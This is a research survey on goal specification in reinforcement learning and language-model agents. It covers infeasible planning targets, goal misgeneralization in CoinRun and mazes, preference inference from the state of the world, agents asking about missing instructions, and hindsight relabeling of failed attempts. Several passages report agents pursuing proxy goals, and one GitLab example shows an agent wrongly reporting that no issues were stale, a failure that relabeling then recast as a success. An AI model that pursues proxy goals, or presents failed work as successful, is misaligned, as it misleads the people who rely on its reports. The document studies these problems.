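Some agents plan by setting intermediate targets. A generator network trained on past experience produces candidate targets, and the planner chooses among them by their estimated value. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when some of these targets are impossible to reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes accepting such targets without checking them as a common failure of planning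 agents.

The main test is a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield and then fight a monster, while avoiding squares of lava. Meeting the monster without both items ends the attempt, and the agent can't put an item down once it has picked it up. Two kinds of target are out of reach:

- A permanently infeasible target is not a state of the game at all. For example, the generator may produce a picture of the grid with no agent in it.
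- A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that the agent can't reach from its present one. An agent that holds the sword can't reach any state in which it doesn't, though it could in a new attempt.

The generator produced these targets itself. About 3% of its proposals were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily infeasible. The game is small enough to calculate exactly which targets the agent can reach and in how many steps, so every error can be identified. The game always has a solution, so only the intermediate targets can be infeasible.

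A few bad proposals can do a lot of damage because the planner favors targets it values highly. It values a target by adding the reward along the way to the discounted value of the state where the agent expects to arrive. It counts that value even if the agent can never get there, so an imaginary state beside the monster with both items in hand can look like an excellent shortcut. LEAP, one of the planners in the tests, links up to three targets in a chain, and a single impossible target makes the whole plan impossible. If each target independently had an 8% chance of being infeasible, 22% of three-target chains would contain at least one infeasible target.

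### Why reached states can't teach impossibility

Under the future rule for hindsight relabeling, every relabeled example has a target that the agent later reached. A network trained only on these examples gets no data on unreachable targets. Its estimate for an unreachable target is therefore a guess based on reachable states that look similar, and more examples of the same kind don't improve it.

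The episode rule also uses earlier states from the attempt, so it can pair an agent that holds the sword with a moment before it found the sword. But an agent that picks up the sword first never has only the shield. The rule therefore never pairs "sword only" with "shield only", although neither state can be reached from the other. It also never supplies a permanently infeasible target, because no attempt can reach one.

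Zhao and colleagues added two relabeling rules to fill these gaps:

- *Pertask* takes the new goal from any past attempt at the same task. It resembles the random rule from the robot-arm experiments.
- *Generate* takes the new goal from the generator, so training includes the kinds of impossible target that the planner will later have to judge.

Their main mixture drew 50% of its examples from the episode rule and 25% from each of the new rules. They gave the episode rule a large share because planning depends most on accurate estimates for nearby, reachable targets.

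### A step count that never settles

These examples train a feasibility evaluator, a separate network that learns by observing the agent. It estimates D(s, g), the number of steps that the agent's current policy needs to get from state s to target g. After each move to a new state s′, the update is

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The program sets D(s′, g) to 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and to infinity if the attempt ends at s′ without satisfying it. For a reachable target, the program counts steps back from this 0, much as DeepCubeA counts from the fixed value of the solved cube. No state satisfies an impossible target, so D is never set to 0 and the estimate keeps rising as each update adds a step.

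The evaluator outputs a probability for each of 16 step counts. Adding up the first few gives the chance of reaching the target within that many steps, and the planner can reject targets for which this chance is too low. The last count covers everything from 16 steps upward, so a distant target can look the same as an impossible one. The estimate also depends on the current policy, so a target that the agent could reach but hasn't yet learned to reach gets a high count too.

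The researchers added the evaluator to LEAP and to another planner, Skipper, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They trained Skipper on 50 layouts of the sword game and tested it on 80 new ones. With the evaluator, Skipper's estimates for both kinds of infeasible target were much closer to the exact answers. It also pursued fewer impossible targets and solved more of the new layouts. LEAP improved in the same ways, although it failed so often on the full-sized sword game that the researchers reported its results on a smaller grid.

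The best mixture of examples depended on the type of fault. Mixtures with more *generate* examples did best in a simpler game without the sword and shield, where every target that belongs to the game stays reachable, so the only infeasible targets are permanently infeasible. In the sword game, Skipper did best on new layouts with a mixture of *episode* and *pertask* examples.

The evaluator also helped Dyna, a method that updates its values using imagined moves as well as real ones. The program discarded an imagined move if the evaluator gave its outcome less than a 5% chance of being reachable in one step. The learned values came closer to the true ones, and the agent performed better.

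In these experiments, the exact distances showed which targets were impossible. Where exact distances can't be computed, the evaluator approximates them, but it estimates only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether anyone wants it to.

This limitation matters when the intended goal is impossible and the success test also accepts states nobody intended. Zhao and colleagues prove that when a target is a set of states, the unreachable ones don't affect whether the agent can reach the set. Suppose a cup is too tall to stand between two boards, but the success test also accepts a cup lying on its side. A perfect evaluator would correctly report that the stated goal is reachable, which would hide the fact that the intended goal is impossible.

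### A coin that always sits at the end

A goal can also be possible and correctly rewarded, but coincide with another goal throughout training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues set up this situation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

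When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward measures.

The stated goal was correct, since the reward depended only on the coin. The fault was in the training levels. In all 100,000 of them, the coin was at the end, so an agent that aimed for the end earned the same training reward as one that aimed for the coin.

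This agent learned with PPO, by playing forward from the usual start rather than by backward construction, so the experiment can't show how often relabeling or a reverse curriculum would produce the same error. The ambiguity in the data does carry over to those methods. PPO also trains a value function, and if the coin and the wall always appear together, the rewards can't determine which of them makes a state valuable.

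Working backward from the goal would not separate them either. A reverse curriculum for this game would begin with a seed in which the agent is at the coin, beside the wall. Random moves from there could carry the agent away from the coin, but the coin would still be beside the wall in every start on the list.

### Checking what the values respond to

Langosco and colleagues also compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. A designer could check values learned by a backward method in the same way, by removing the object that is supposed to matter and seeing whether the value changes.

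However, the value function did not fully predict the agent's behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, even though the estimated value was highest just before the wall. The value network had learned to favour the wall, while the policy had learned to keep moving right. Inspecting the values can therefore reveal a problem without showing which goal the agent will pursue.

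The raw success rate was less informative. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer is more likely to run into the coin by accident.

### How many exceptions are enough

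A little variety in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variety helped further. Training doesn't have to cover every coin position, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

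In a maze test, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may be too few. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may produce that agent. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and the coin experiment shows that training can do better.

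Their remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. They prove that an ideal version of the method prevents the error. In tests on grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but they sometimes failed. The remedy works only if the available mazes include some with the cheese away from the corner, and if the reward is correct in those mazes.

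A reverse curriculum might discard the mazes that could correct an agent that always runs to the corner, wherever the cheese is. The method of Florensa and colleagues drops starting states from which the agent rarely succeeds. If a program applied this rule to whole mazes, it would drop those with the cheese outside the corner, because the agent would almost never succeed in them.

### Which goal the agent picks up

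When two features of a goal always appear together in training, the agent's preference between them depends on which the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mainly learned the colour.

In a larger experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, again with PPO, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that the researchers could use some of them to score each object, then correctly predict which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

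Most of the agents trained on one object and then another, and they kept some preference for the first object's features even when the second object lacked them. When the objects shared a feature, reversing the order could also change the final preferences considerably. A designer who corrects a goal partway through training therefore can't assume that the further training has removed the old one.

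An agent can also come to value something that was only a means to the goal. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Backups give value to keys because keys lead to chests, which becomes a problem when the keys keep that value after they stop being useful.

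*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many of these examples depend on very simple systems and that none comes close to the kind of error that could cause a catastrophe. It adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from CoinRun to the most capable agents. But the training levels would be just as ambiguous for a larger network, although it might have background knowledge that the game-playing agents lacked and that would help it choose between the two goals.

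### What an unbroken vase reveals

A designer may also state the goal correctly but omit what the robot should leave alone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the robot infer the missing preferences from the state of its environment. People have already been acting there, so that state reflects what they care about.

In the main example of "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice was walking around the room before the robot got there, and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she probably took care to avoid it.

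The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), works backward in time from the robot's first state, s₀. It describes each possible reward by a list of weights θ, one for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For each θ, it considers all the ways in which Alice could have acted before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

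The program assumes that Alice usually picks actions that lead to more reward but sometimes makes mistakes. It then looks for weights that make the observed room likely, starting from a prior assumption about which weights are plausible. It adds the inferred reward to the stated one, and the robot acts on the total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when Alice crosses the room once, the vase has a 98% chance of staying intact if she cares about it and a 40% chance if she doesn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, finding the vase intact means there is a 71% chance that she cares. If she has crossed the room three times, the chance rises to 94%. A carpet provides much less evidence, because walking on it leaves no trace.

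Shah and colleagues compared RLSP in small grid worlds with a robot that used only the stated reward and two robots with added penalties. One was penalized for any change in the room's features, and the other for actions that made some states harder to reach.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
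| Also avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, as the reward asks | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered, unasked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

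In the toy train test, the robot penalized for change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. Both penalties also discouraged the robot from using up a battery to keep the train running. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the working train that Alice wanted the train to run.

RLSP failed in the last test because the vase was far from any sensible route for Alice. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence that she did. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it also considered starting points from which her shortest route would have broken the vase.

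The method requires the program to know how every action changes the world and the designer to list the relevant features by hand. If the list omits broken vases, the robot can't infer anything about them, just as an achieved-goal map can't represent an object it leaves out. The program also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too long, the robot still tends to learn what to avoid, but it may conclude that she doesn't care about apples because she has picked so few. Some preferences leave no evidence of human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the air, which people didn't put there.

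The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, so it can conflict with the stated reward, which usually requires a change. RLSP adds the two, so the robot may walk around the vase without Alice ever learning that her instruction was incomplete. The conflict can also reveal the omission, because RLSP infers a negative weight for broken vases that the stated reward lacks. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice about such conflicts and ask what she wants.

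### Instructions with details removed

Language-model agents can ask such questions in plain words. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do when an instruction leaves out something they need. The benchmark tests agents that are already trained, so it can't show how a missing detail would affect learned values.

The researchers started with fully specified tasks in office work, software repair and the use of online tools. They removed one or two details from each, such as the required output, a numerical limit, the location of a file or the meaning of a term, and had agents attempt each altered task three times. They classified the missing detail as critical if the agents always failed and harmless if the agents always succeeded. The remaining cases had mixed results. The final benchmark has 285 altered tasks.

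In one version of the test, the agents had no way to ask for help. In the other, they could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. The table gives the results for the 100 tasks with online tools, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
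|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 77% instead of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro.) The drop is this large partly because the researchers chose a set of tasks in which half lacked a critical detail. On that half, the models succeeded on 8% to 14% of tasks without asking questions and on 52% to 76% when they asked them.

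The agents asked much less often in software repair. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and gained nothing from it. GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. These rates may overstate how readily agents ask in ordinary use, because the agents had been told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

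Asking did not always help. A language model acting as judge found that the agent had asked too little in 48% of failed attempts that included a question, compared with 26% of all attempts that included one. The agents also adjusted to how patient the user seemed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help. When told that the user was very busy, it asked only 124 and completed less of the work.

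Vague details in an instruction could hurt an agent's performance more than missing ones. One office task asked for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. Pu and colleagues could delete the colour or replace it with "a specific shade of blue". Across more than 200 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% when details were missing and 19.2% when they were vague. The researchers suggest that vague wording often leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

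The researchers could identify wrong guesses because they had tests written for the complete task. Someone without those tests could run the agent several times and compare the results. If one run produces a payroll for April and another a payroll for May, the instruction probably left out the month. This check fails when every run makes the same wrong guess.

The benchmark also excludes some of the omissions that are hardest to notice. The researchers discarded a shortened request if it still described a complete but different task and the agents carried it out consistently. Their example is a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that becomes a request for all users. The shortened request states too broad a goal, but an agent that lists every user has followed it exactly and has no reason to ask about ages. The researchers discarded 18 of 233 candidates in the office tasks under this rule.

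## Language-model agents whose failures are given new instructions

In the robot tasks, the goal was usually a position, so a short function could compute which goal a failed attempt had reached. Agents built on language models often receive their goals as sentences. An agent that uses websites on someone's behalf might finish on a page that fits thousands of possible requests, and one of them has to be chosen as the new goal. Researchers usually have another language model read the attempt and write an instruction for it. That instruction can describe something that never happened, so these methods also need a judge to confirm that the attempt carried it out. Hindsight experience replay doesn't need this check because it replaces the original goal with one the attempt reached.

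### One booking, three true instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Lisbon on 3 May. The site lists four flights:

| Departure | Route | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 07:10 | Via Madrid | $390 |
| 09:40 | Via Paris | $450 |
| 13:20 | Direct | $520 |
| 18:05 | Direct | $610 |

The agent sorts them by price and books the 07:10, when it should have booked the 13:20. Each of these new instructions is true of what it did:

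| New instruction | Flights that satisfy it | What the attempt teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight from Boston to Lisbon on 3 May | All four | How to search, enter passenger details and pay |
| Book the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon on 3 May | Whichever is cheapest | The same, and how to compare prices |
| Book the 07:10 flight to Lisbon via Madrid on 3 May | Only the 07:10 | How to find a particular flight, whatever it costs |

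None of these instructions teaches the agent to check whether a flight is direct, which it failed to do. "Book the cheapest flight with one stop" would also match what the agent did, and would give it a reason to look at the number of stops. A judge would confirm all of these instructions, so it can't choose between them. A cautious writer may prefer the broadest one, since an instruction with fewer conditions has fewer ways to be wrong.

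A new instruction also doesn't express a goal that anyone had. Nobody wanted a flight via Madrid, for example, so the judge can check only whether the instruction accurately describes what the agent did, not whether it matches what someone meant.

A failed attempt can be relabeled without a writer to compose the new instruction. *RELACE* (2026) uses the narrowest possible relabeling: it tells the model to reach the exact final observation of the earlier attempt, then computes how probable the agent's recorded actions are under that goal. People can also supply the instructions. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) studies a learner that never sees a reward or an expert's solution. Instead, a teacher describes an instruction that the learner's behaviour would have correctly followed. Such descriptions are easy to provide because someone who can't operate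 a robot can still say what it did.

### AgentHER, step by step

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applied relabeling to the failed attempts that most training pipelines throw away. The method has five steps:

1. A detector assigns each failure to one of six types, such as "incomplete" or "constraint violation". It discards attempts that produced nothing useful or contain serious reasoning errors.
2. The program summarises what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the attempt.
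3. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary and writes a new user request. It also sees the original request, but only as a guide to style, and it gives its new request a confidence score.
4. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the new request and the whole attempt. It should accept the request only if the attempt supports every claim in it. The writer gets up to three tries.
5. The accepted pairs become training examples for an agent to imitate. The program also trains the agent to treat the attempt as a better response to the new request than to the original one.

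Some requests can skip the check in step 4. If no request passes both models, the program can fall back on one that the writer scored slightly below the acceptance threshold, without running the second model on it. With a threshold of 0.5, this lets in requests with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, which are among the writer's least certain.

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, and ToolBench, which tests whether agents can use online services. On WebArena, a deliberately weak agent produced 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 tasks. Ding reserved another 200 tasks for testing. The program accepted new requests for 2,144 of the failures, and relabeling all 3,000 cost $2.98. The table gives success rates after training.

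| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, with relabeled failures | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, with relabeled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 29.9% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9% | 37.7% | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4% | 24.8% | 58.3% | 69.0% |

Part of the gain doesn't depend on accurate labels. When Ding gave the failures random requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 20.4%, 2.6 points above training on successes alone. Even mislabeled attempts may show a model how to operate a website. The other 6.1 points of the gain required requests that matched the attempts.

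These models date from 2024, and stronger agents may benefit less. When the trained Qwen model collected its own failures for two more rounds, its success rate rose only to 27.9% and then to 28.2%. The share of failures that the program could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

### How many of the new instructions are wrong

Three doctoral students checked 200 new requests from each benchmark against the attempts. On WebArena, the writer model accepted 169 requests when it was the only judge, and about 10 of them (5.9%) were wrong. When both models had to accept a request, 137 passed and about 4 (2.9%) were wrong. On ToolBench, adding the second model lowered the error rate from 7.7% to 4.0%. With so few errors, chance could explain part of the difference.

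The second model also rejected many good requests. If the 137 WebArena requests were all among the 169, it removed about 6 bad ones and 26 good ones. Adding it raised the success rate of the trained 7-billion-parameter model by 0.8 points.

Model judges did much worse in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Experts labeled whether each of 1,302 attempts by web agents had fulfilled its instruction. When the best of 12 model judges labeled an attempt a success, the experts agreed only about 70% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the model that writes AgentHER's requests, the figure was 61.5% or 64.5%, depending on the format in which it received the final page.

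The two results are compatible because the judges faced different mixtures of valid and invalid cases. About 171 of Ding's 200 WebArena requests were valid, including some that the program rejected, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 85% of the time. If a judge accepts 85% of valid pairs and 20% of invalid ones, 96% of the pairs it accepts will be valid when 85% of all pairs are valid, but only 52% will be when 20% of all pairs are valid, as might happen when a weak agent attempts hard tasks. AgentHER's error rate is therefore low in large part because it is easy to write a true sentence about something that has already happened.

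Accuracy on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how close an agent was to a written goal. The models' error rose by 138% in kinds of environment that were absent from their training data.

### Fitting the goal to the behaviour

AgentHER instructs the writer to produce a new request for which the attempt is "a PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution." This discourages false labels, but it also requires the writer to leave out any condition the agent failed to meet. Such conditions are common, since constraint violations made up 30.7% of the WebArena failures.

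One of Ding's own examples shows how this can hide a mistake. A user asked for all their open issues on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recently updated issues instead of old ones, got 8, and reported that no issues were stale. The failure detector concluded that no issue met the user's condition, but the other 3 were presumably the ones the user wanted.

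The new request is for all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it because the site had returned 11 issues with those details, even though the agent counted only 8 in its summary. The new request omits the condition that would have revealed the mistake, so the attempt is now treated as a correct example of a different task.

In another example, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu and late Sunday hours. The new request asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The judges' explanation describes the missing conditions as "satisfied vacuously", but removing a condition isn't the same as satisfying it. It also cites only a rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't show that the restaurant was the best rated.

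Pu and colleagues deleted details from instructions to see whether agents would notice. Relabeling also routinely deletes details, and the ones it removes are the conditions the agent handles badly.

Suppose 1,000 users ask for the cheapest direct flight, and the agent meets the price condition 90% of the time and the direct condition 10% of the time, independently. It fulfils 90 requests, so training on successes alone gives 90 examples, all of which ask for a direct flight. If the program also relabels every failure and mentions "direct" only when the booked flight was direct, there are 1,000 examples, of which 100 ask for a direct flight. Relabelling therefore adds 10 examples that ask for a direct flight, but reduces their share of the training data from 100% to 10%.

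This might do no harm, since an example that never mentions direct flights doesn't teach the agent to ignore requests for them. AgentHER's preference training also helps, because it marks the attempt as a poor response to the original request. Without this training, the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 26.5% to 24.0%. The new requests also covered 14 of 18 kinds of task, compared with 11 for the original successes, but this count doesn't show whether requests within each kind kept the difficult conditions.

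### Relabeling while a robot trains

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel failures during training and keep the reward for the original task. Their robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The learning algorithm, GRPO, makes a group of attempts at one instruction and compares each with the rest:

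advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the robot learns nothing from them.

When a group's average reward is below 0.8, the program picks one of the group's failed attempts at random. A vision-language model is given the attempt's video and a list of the objects in the scene, and outputs either a new instruction or "Nothing". In a separate query, the same model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for an uncertain result.

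Suppose a robot is told to put a green container in a bowl and fails in all eight attempts, but in two of them it puts a roll of tape in the bowl. Under the instruction "put the tape in the bowl", the average reward is 0.25, so the two successes each have an advantage of 1.73 and the six failures each have −0.58. Scoring all eight attempts under the new instruction keeps the six failures in the data. Ordinary relabeling leaves such failures out, which causes hindsight bias.

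In simulated household tasks with instructions that differed from those in the robot's demonstrations, the method matched GRPO's final performance after 6 rounds of training instead of about 30. On a physical arm, success at the container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

One simulated task tested whether the new instructions would distract the robot from the original one. The robot had to close a microwave and at first never succeeded. Some of its failures were relabeled "Put the mug inside the microwave", so training could have taught it to reach for the mug. Instead, its success rate rose to 94%, and it stopped reaching for the mug when told to close the microwave. Training on the original reward probably helped, because reaching for the mug never earned it. When Xu and colleagues shuffled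 the new instructions between groups, the success rate fell to zero.

Xu and colleagues did not measure how often the labels were wrong, but they present one as a hallucination, in which the model wrote that the robot had poured a wine bottle's contents into a bowl. Removing the list of objects, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option slowed learning, which suggests that limiting what the model can write prevents some errors.

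### Trying the new task again

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the agent's model unchanged and builds a written collection of advice for it to consult. Some of the material comes from relabeling, in which a language model summarises a failed attempt and writes a task that the behaviour would have solved. The agent then tries that task from the beginning, and the program grades the new attempt.

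Running the agent again is a stricter test than rereading the old attempt, because a lucky result may not happen twice. But it still requires a way to grade the new task. The OSWorld benchmark has scripts that check the results of its own tasks, but a task that a model has just invented has no such script.

Kirtania and colleagues began with equal numbers of successes and failures. Relabeling turned about half of the failures into successes, and successes then made up about two thirds of the mixture. These figures don't quite agree, since converting half of the failures would give three quarters. The table compares success rates with and without relabeling, using BREW's best search method.

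| Benchmark | No advice | BREW without relabeling | BREW with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, computer use (o3) | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, computer use (GPT-5.2) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

The gains are consistent, but the program relabeled only about ten attempts for OSWorld, so another sample might give quite different results.

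BREW turns failures into warnings and successes into recipes. In the flight example, the original failure might produce the warning that sorting by price puts flights with stops first. The relabeled success might produce the recipe "to book the cheapest flight, sort by price and take the first result". A designer can read both and see that the recipe needs a condition, which is much harder to see in a trained model's weights.

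### Tasks written from recorded activity

*Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach, backward construction, in which a language model writes training tasks to match what an agent did, whether or not the attempt failed. A program first generates tasks from a website's or application's documentation and has an agent attempt them. The language model then writes new instructions for every continuous stretch of steps in each attempt. A ten-step attempt contains 55 such stretches.

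Two models check each result, and both must find it coherent and consistent with its instruction. For WebArena, the program kept 10,456 of 32,319 examples. The models also rejected examples that seemed unnatural, so the rejection rate isn't an error rate. One of the two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the instructions, so the check was only partly independent.

Backward construction, which writes new instructions to fit what the agent did, raised the WebArena success rate of Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model, from 4.7% to 24.2%. Training on the same kind of attempts with their original instructions raised it to 10.2%. The new instructions fit the attempts better but also supply many more examples, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. With the amount of text held equal, training on stretches of fewer than five steps gave a higher success rate than training on stretches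 of ten or more (13.5% against 10.6%), and a mixture of lengths worked best.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has an agent explore a website without a task. Every four steps, a model tries to describe the activity so far as a sensible task, and the program ends the attempt if the model can't. Because exploration is often roundabout, the program later replaces the agent's actions with ones that suit the new instruction. Training on the resulting examples raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%. A single larger Llama model explored, wrote the instructions and judged them. When Lù and colleagues tested a version of this judge, experts agreed with only 52.5% of its success verdicts.

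Murty and colleagues describe their instructions as "feasible by definition", since the agent has already carried out the steps. Models that invent tasks in advance sometimes generate impossible ones, such as deleting a forum post that the user has no right to delete. Leaving out such tasks makes training more efficient, but the agent then gets no practice at telling a user that a task can't be done. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in agents trained only on targets they had reached.

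In other methods, the new instruction may not closely match what the agent did. *OS-Genesis* (2024) describes a single recorded action, such as opening a menu, then proposes a larger task that might include it and has a model attempt the whole task. The new task can therefore require more than the agent has already done. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) writes instructions for the paths of agents that have strayed from their route. It gives more weight to instructions that match the path well, because the model that writes them can describe things that weren't there.

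In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that 40.9% of 34,772 candidate attempts by agents at tasks such as customer service contained at most two decisions suitable for training. Only 10.0% contained a suitable decision made after a real error, such as a failed account lookup. Their program therefore starts by identifying a rare sequence of events, then builds a task that requires it and has a stronger model carry out the task. Training on the results raised average scores on three benchmarks by 16.9 to 29.8 points over the untrained models.

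These counts show which situations are rare. They don't show which skills an agent loses when instructions are written to suit its behaviour, and none of these studies measured that loss directly. Researchers could measure it by giving agents requests with several conditions and recording how often the agents meet each condition before and after training on relabeled failures.

### Errors that the judge can't see

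AgentHER's second model receives the new instruction and the attempt, but not the original instruction. The doctoral students who checked the labels didn't see the original either. This kind of check can catch a new instruction that doesn't match the attempt, and the evidence suggests that it catches some, but it can't reveal that the original instruction was wrong.

Suppose no airline flies direct from Boston to Lisbon, so every request for a direct flight fails. Without relabeling, a designer who looks through the failures may realise why. Relabeling adds the same attempts to the training data as accepted successes at other tasks. The restaurant request may be a real example of this, since AgentHER's detector found no Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in the city.

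The original test can also be too strict. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the attempts experts considered successful. A program that relies on such a check will relabel some attempts that fulfilled the original request. AgentHER's preference training would then teach the agent that a correct response was a poor one. The detector in its first step is unlikely to prevent this, because its answer format lists six types of failure but not success.

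The judge can also miss damage the agent does along the way. If the agent had bought travel insurance that nobody asked for, all three flight instructions would still fit what it did. Asking a judge about side effects may not help much. When Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for unnecessary actions that might have side effects, the experts agreed with only about 7% of its warnings.

Designers can find some of these errors using information that relabeling programs already have. Xu and colleagues keep measuring success at the original task, so an impossible task would still show a success rate of zero even if the robot carried out many new instructions. A designer could also compare each original request with its replacement and count which conditions disappear. In the calculation with 1,000 flight requests, "direct" disappears from 900 of the 910 relabeled failures. Either the agent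 ignores the word or there are few direct flights to book, and the designer would have to read some of the attempts to find out which. The detector's explanation wouldn't settle this, because it can be wrong. In the GitLab example, it attributed the failure to an empty result when the agent had apparently made a mistake.

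## Formal theorems that say something other than what was meant

A language model that judges web tasks sometimes concludes that the agent carried out an instruction when it did not. Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a computer can check every step of a proof. But a valid proof is still a failure if it proves a different statement from the one intended.

### How a prover works backward from a statement

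A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a precise language. In Lean, a widely used one, the prover starts with the statement as the goal and applies commands called tactics. Each tactic settles a goal or replaces it with simpler subgoals, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. Lean's kernel then checks the proof.

Suppose the statement is "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". One tactic assumes that P and Q are true. A second tactic splits the remaining goal into two subgoals, Q and P, and one more tactic proves each from the assumption.

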